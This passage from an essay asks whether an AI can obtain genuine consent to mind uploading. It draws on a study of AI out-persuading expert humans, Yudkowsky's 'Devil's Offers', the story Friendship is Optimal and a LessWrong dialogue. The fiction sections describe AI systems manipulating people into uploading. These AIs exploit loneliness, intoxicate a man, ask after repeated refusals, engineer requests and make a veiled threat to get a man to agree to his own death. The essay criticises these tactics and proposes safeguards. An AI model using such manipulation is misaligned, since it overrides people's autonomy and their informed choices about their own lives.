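No AI can predict a person this well yet, but current models already change minds more effectively than skilled humans do, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

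The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours each researching them. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

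The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. By then, the researchers had coached the debaters to compete against it.

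So if the AI answers Ana's questions honestly and at length, it may also be using one of the most effective known methods of persuasion. It is usually good to be persuaded by information, but the participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with a change of mind. Ana might likewise be persuaded by the number of the AI's arguments without having judged whether any of them was sound.

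The experiments are limited evidence about Ana. The models were instructed to persuade, the participants were paid volunteers, and the only real stake was £1. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and Ana may have read a good deal about uploading. Nobody has shown that an AI could talk someone into or out of a decision like hers. But a superintelligent AI would presumably be far more persuasive than these models.

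### Answering, mentioning and pressing

How much the AI can infer from Ana's yes also depends on who raised the subject. She came to the AI with a request, so the wish was already her own unless the AI had shaped her views in earlier conversations.

Someone who goes to the AI about a bad knee and hears that uploading is available is in a different position. Mentioning an option isn't wrong in itself, since we expect doctors to mention treatments their patients have never heard of. An AI that kept quiet about uploading would also influence what people chose. Its silence could deprive Eva, who has six months to live, of a chance of survival. But some suggestions put pressure on people even if made only once. If the AI told a sick father, unprompted, that an emulation could soon look after his son better than he could, he might feel selfish for staying alive. A reasonable policy would be to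 mention uploading only to people for whom the AI thinks it is a good bet. An AI that believes uploading kills would then rarely mention it to anyone healthy.

Pressing an offer means continuing to make it after the person has said no. Suppose a man doesn't want to upload, but on any given day there is a 1 percent chance that he would say yes because he was tired or lonely. If the AI asks him every day and each day is independent, the chance of at least one yes within 300 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The AI needs only one yes, but a yes that comes after hundreds of refusals is weak evidence of what he wants.

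### Devil's offers

In "Devil's Offers" (2008), Yudkowsky rejected his earlier view that a benevolent superintelligence should go around offering people options and doing as they asked. He wrote that he had held this view partly because it was easy to persuade others of it, since people find the future less frightening if they imagine themselves in control of it. He had come to think that human choice was too fragile to rely on so heavily, and he was ready to accept that a benevolent superintelligence might not offer certain choices at all.

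Yudkowsky's example is John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligences called Sophotechs help people alter their own minds however they like. No one may force a cure on a person who doesn't regret the change, so one rash decision can permanently destroy someone's memory or judgement. Yudkowsky complains that the Sophotechs expose people to temptations far worse than any they would face on their own. His general principle is that "Offering people powers beyond their own is not always helping them."

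He suggests that the more dangerous an act is, the more of the work people should have to do themselves. If it is very dangerous, they might have to do the science as well as the engineering, and an AI in charge of the world might even be justified in banning textbooks on the subject. He hopes that anyone clever enough to do it unaided will also be clever enough to decide against it. He thinks this respects free will more than forbidding people to use powers they have developed themselves. Gravity similarly makes it hard for people to go into space and die there, but no one considers that tyranny, and people who work hard enough can build a spaceship.

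Under this proposal, Ana would have to invent uploading herself. She is 70, so that amounts to a refusal, and an AI that also banned the textbooks would be hindering her. The proposal would also select for the wrong ability. One commenter objected that being able to recreate a power is not a strong sign that someone will use it well. This is especially true of uploading, because a neurosurgeon who built her own scanner would learn a lot about synapses but nothing about whether the emulation would be her. Yudkowsky's approach makes more sense for dangers people would discover while doing the work. For example, someone who wanted to be less aggressive might find that the same change would remove their ambition.

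Another commenter, writing about three years later, proposed a narrower limit. The AI would refuse to help with decisions whose predictable consequences would horrify the people they affect, such as endless torture or complete destruction, but it would not stop people from destroying themselves by their own efforts. Anyone who wanted more protection could ask the AI to remove other options for them. Someone else asked how to tell which consequences were horrifying enough.

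Uploading causes a different problem for this rule, because the emulation would be pleased even if Ana had died. To apply the rule to Ana herself, the AI has to ask how she would feel now if she shared its beliefs. That is a question about her informed preference, and the AI would be using its own theory of identity to answer it.

### An AI that needs a yes

*Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story by the pseudonymous author Iceman, imagines an AI that may not upload anyone without their consent. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the AI runs a My Little Pony game, and its only goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It can do this best for people who live inside the game, so it wants everyone to upload, a process that destroys their bodies. Its programming forbids coercion, but defines coercion narrowly and does not require informed consent.

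Almost everyone eventually uploads. The AI persuades David, who is lonely, by playing on his failures in dating. Lars, who helps run the game for the money, gets drunk on a single virtual beer, probably because the AI has put alcohol into his blood. Being drunk makes him easier to persuade. The AI keeps asking people who have refused, and TV Tropes points out that it would accept a yes given in anger or frustration.

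The consent rule gives this AI a reason to produce consent, because consent is the only thing it still needs, but it doesn't make the AI care what people want. A better rule would exclude some of its methods, since Lars was drunk when he consented and people who snap at a persistent salesman haven't really agreed. But the AI can also arrange events so that people come to want what it wants. After a miserable first month as a pony, Lars asks the AI to alter his mind so that he enjoys being one. He complains that it should have led him to ask sooner, then realises that the miserable month was how it led him to ask. He is sober by then and wants what he asks for, but the AI planned his request.

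Bukal, a reader of the story, concludes that anyone who talks to a superintelligence will probably leave in the state of mind it wants them to have. If that is right, checking that Ana is calm, sober and informed is not enough. What the AI is trying to achieve by talking to her also matters.

A story can't show that real people would give in, because its author decides whether they do. Iceman has also become sceptical of some common arguments about AI risk, and *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) disputes the idea that training would give an AI hidden goals that differ from its training objective. This criticism doesn't affect what the story suggests about consent rules, because the AI in the story pursues the goal its maker gave it and keeps to the letter of its consent rule.

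### When the original is still alive

In a dialogue published on LessWrong in 2022, an AI offers to upload a man called B, who hesitates when he hears that this will destroy his brain. The AI instead scans him harmlessly and returns a week later to show him his copy's life in a simulation. B is pleased until the AI says it will now kill him and use his atoms to improve the simulation.

B refuses. The AI replies that he signed up for the upload, that his copy is begging him to agree, and that the resources he would use in an ordinary lifetime could give the copy eons of happiness. It can't touch him without his explicit permission, so it keeps looking for a way to get it. When he orders it to stop persuading him, it asks whether it may make a prediction instead, which is that other copies of him may come to harm unless he agrees.

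The AI treats B's interest in being uploaded as consent to his death, although he had objected to losing his brain before the scan. Even if he had agreed to die afterwards, he could have changed his mind, just as a patient who signs a consent form can still call off the operation. A rule that only requires consent doesn't specify what that consent covers or how long it lasts, and this AI decides both to suit itself.

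The AI also exploits the fact that two people now have B's memories. Its makers told it to serve B's wishes, but the B in the room wants to live and the B in the simulation wants the other's atoms. The AI adds up their happiness and sides with the copy, whose happiness takes fewer resources to produce. The dialogue suggests that the trouble comes from B's preferences, which are inconsistent over time, so the AI can cite his past and simulated selves against his present one. The dialogue is meant for people who think we can solve alignment without first working out what is valuable.

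Treating each of them as the principal for his own life is a simpler solution to part of the problem. The copy may know exactly what B wanted before the scan, but that gives him no authority to consent to B's death, just as a man can't sign a consent form for his identical twin. They would still need rules about shared matters such as B's savings, which B should settle before the scan. We would not hold anyone to a promise to be killed, even one they had undoubtedly made. So B's earlier agreement would not bind either man to die, even if both are continuations of the B who signed up.

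After a destructive upload, the original Ana is no longer there to object, so the AI can't take silence as a sign that her consent still holds. It also shouldn't count the emulation's future gratitude as a reason for the scan. If an AI could justify its actions by creating people who approved of them, it could justify almost anything.

### Safeguards for consent

Several safeguards would make Ana's answer more likely to be her own. An instruction-following AI has few reasons to adopt them unless someone tells it to, but it also has the least motive to steer her, because it has no preference about her answer. An intent-aligned AI has a strong reason not to manipulate her. If it chose wording that would get a yes from anybody, it would learn nothing from her yes about what she wanted.

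| Safeguard | Instruction-following AI | Intent-aligned AI | Value-aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral disclosure** of the AI's credence and reasons | Has a reason if its orders include being truthful and balanced | Needs an answer that it did not produce itself | Respects her right to decide about her own life |
| **Waiting period** | Has a reason only if someone orders it | Can tell a lasting wish from a passing one | Wants to avoid an irreversible mistake |
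| **Independent advisers** | Has a reason only if someone orders it | May learn that it has misunderstood her | Limits its own power over her |
| **Consent she can revoke** until the scan | Follows her latest instruction | Her wishes may have changed | She keeps authority over her life until the end |
| **Keeping the original alive** where possible | Has a reason only if she accepts a different procedure | Has a reason if she would still get what she wants | Avoids a possible death |

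To disclose its view neutrally, the AI could tell Ana how likely it thinks uploading is to kill her, explain whether it is worried about the scan, consciousness or identity, and present the best argument against its view. People who disagree about uploading could write the text together in advance, so that the AI couldn't tailor it to her. Keeping the text short would reduce persuasion by volume, but it could still persuade her. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by almost 10 points. A fixed text also can't answer Ana's questions, so the AI would have to answer them itself, and it should keep a record of what it tells her.

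A waiting period would give the AI's influence time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Ana waited that long, her answer would probably depend less on the AI's phrasing, but the AI would have to stay silent about uploading in the meantime, since months of daily conversation could increase its influence. People may also forget good arguments as easily as bad ones, so she should have a written copy of the arguments on both sides to reread before she decides.

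Independent advisers would have to be human, because a copy of the AI would only repeat its view. They shouldn't debate the AI in front of Ana, since even elite debaters who had two four-hour coaching sessions persuaded people less than AI did in the experiments. An adviser could instead meet her alone once the AI had finished. A friend or her own doctor might be best. The human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have the same advantage over someone people know and trust. The adviser would still depend on the AI for facts about the procedure, and the AI could influence the adviser too. Reading the record of the AI's conversations with Ana would help the adviser notice if it had been pressuring her.

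If consent is revocable, a single no from Ana should stop the procedure, but a yes should count only if she repeats it on separate occasions. She might expect to panic at the last moment and ask the AI to ignore her if she does. Wright's novel has a similar arrangement, the Werewolf Contract, which lets a guardian use force to protect people from harmful changes to their own minds. When a commenter defended these contracts, Yudkowsky asked what gave a past self the right to coerce a future one, and whether the past self knew better. The commenter replied that the contracts guard against temporary lapses in rationality. This is a better argument for letting a guardian stop an upload than for letting the AI carry one out while Ana protests, because she can ask again next month if the guardian wrongly stops it, but she gets no second chance if the AI wrongly ignores her.

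If the AI could develop a harmless scan, it could keep the original Ana alive and avoid the risk of killing her. But the scan might not give her what she wants. She hopes to wake up in the computer, and the woman who got up from the table would still be 70. Ana might turn the scan down for that reason, saying that she would be the one left behind. That claim is the first step in Chalmers's argument for pessimism. Unless she accepts a closest-continuer theory, it gives her a reason to doubt that she would survive a destructive scan, and she would have found that reason by thinking about what she wants.
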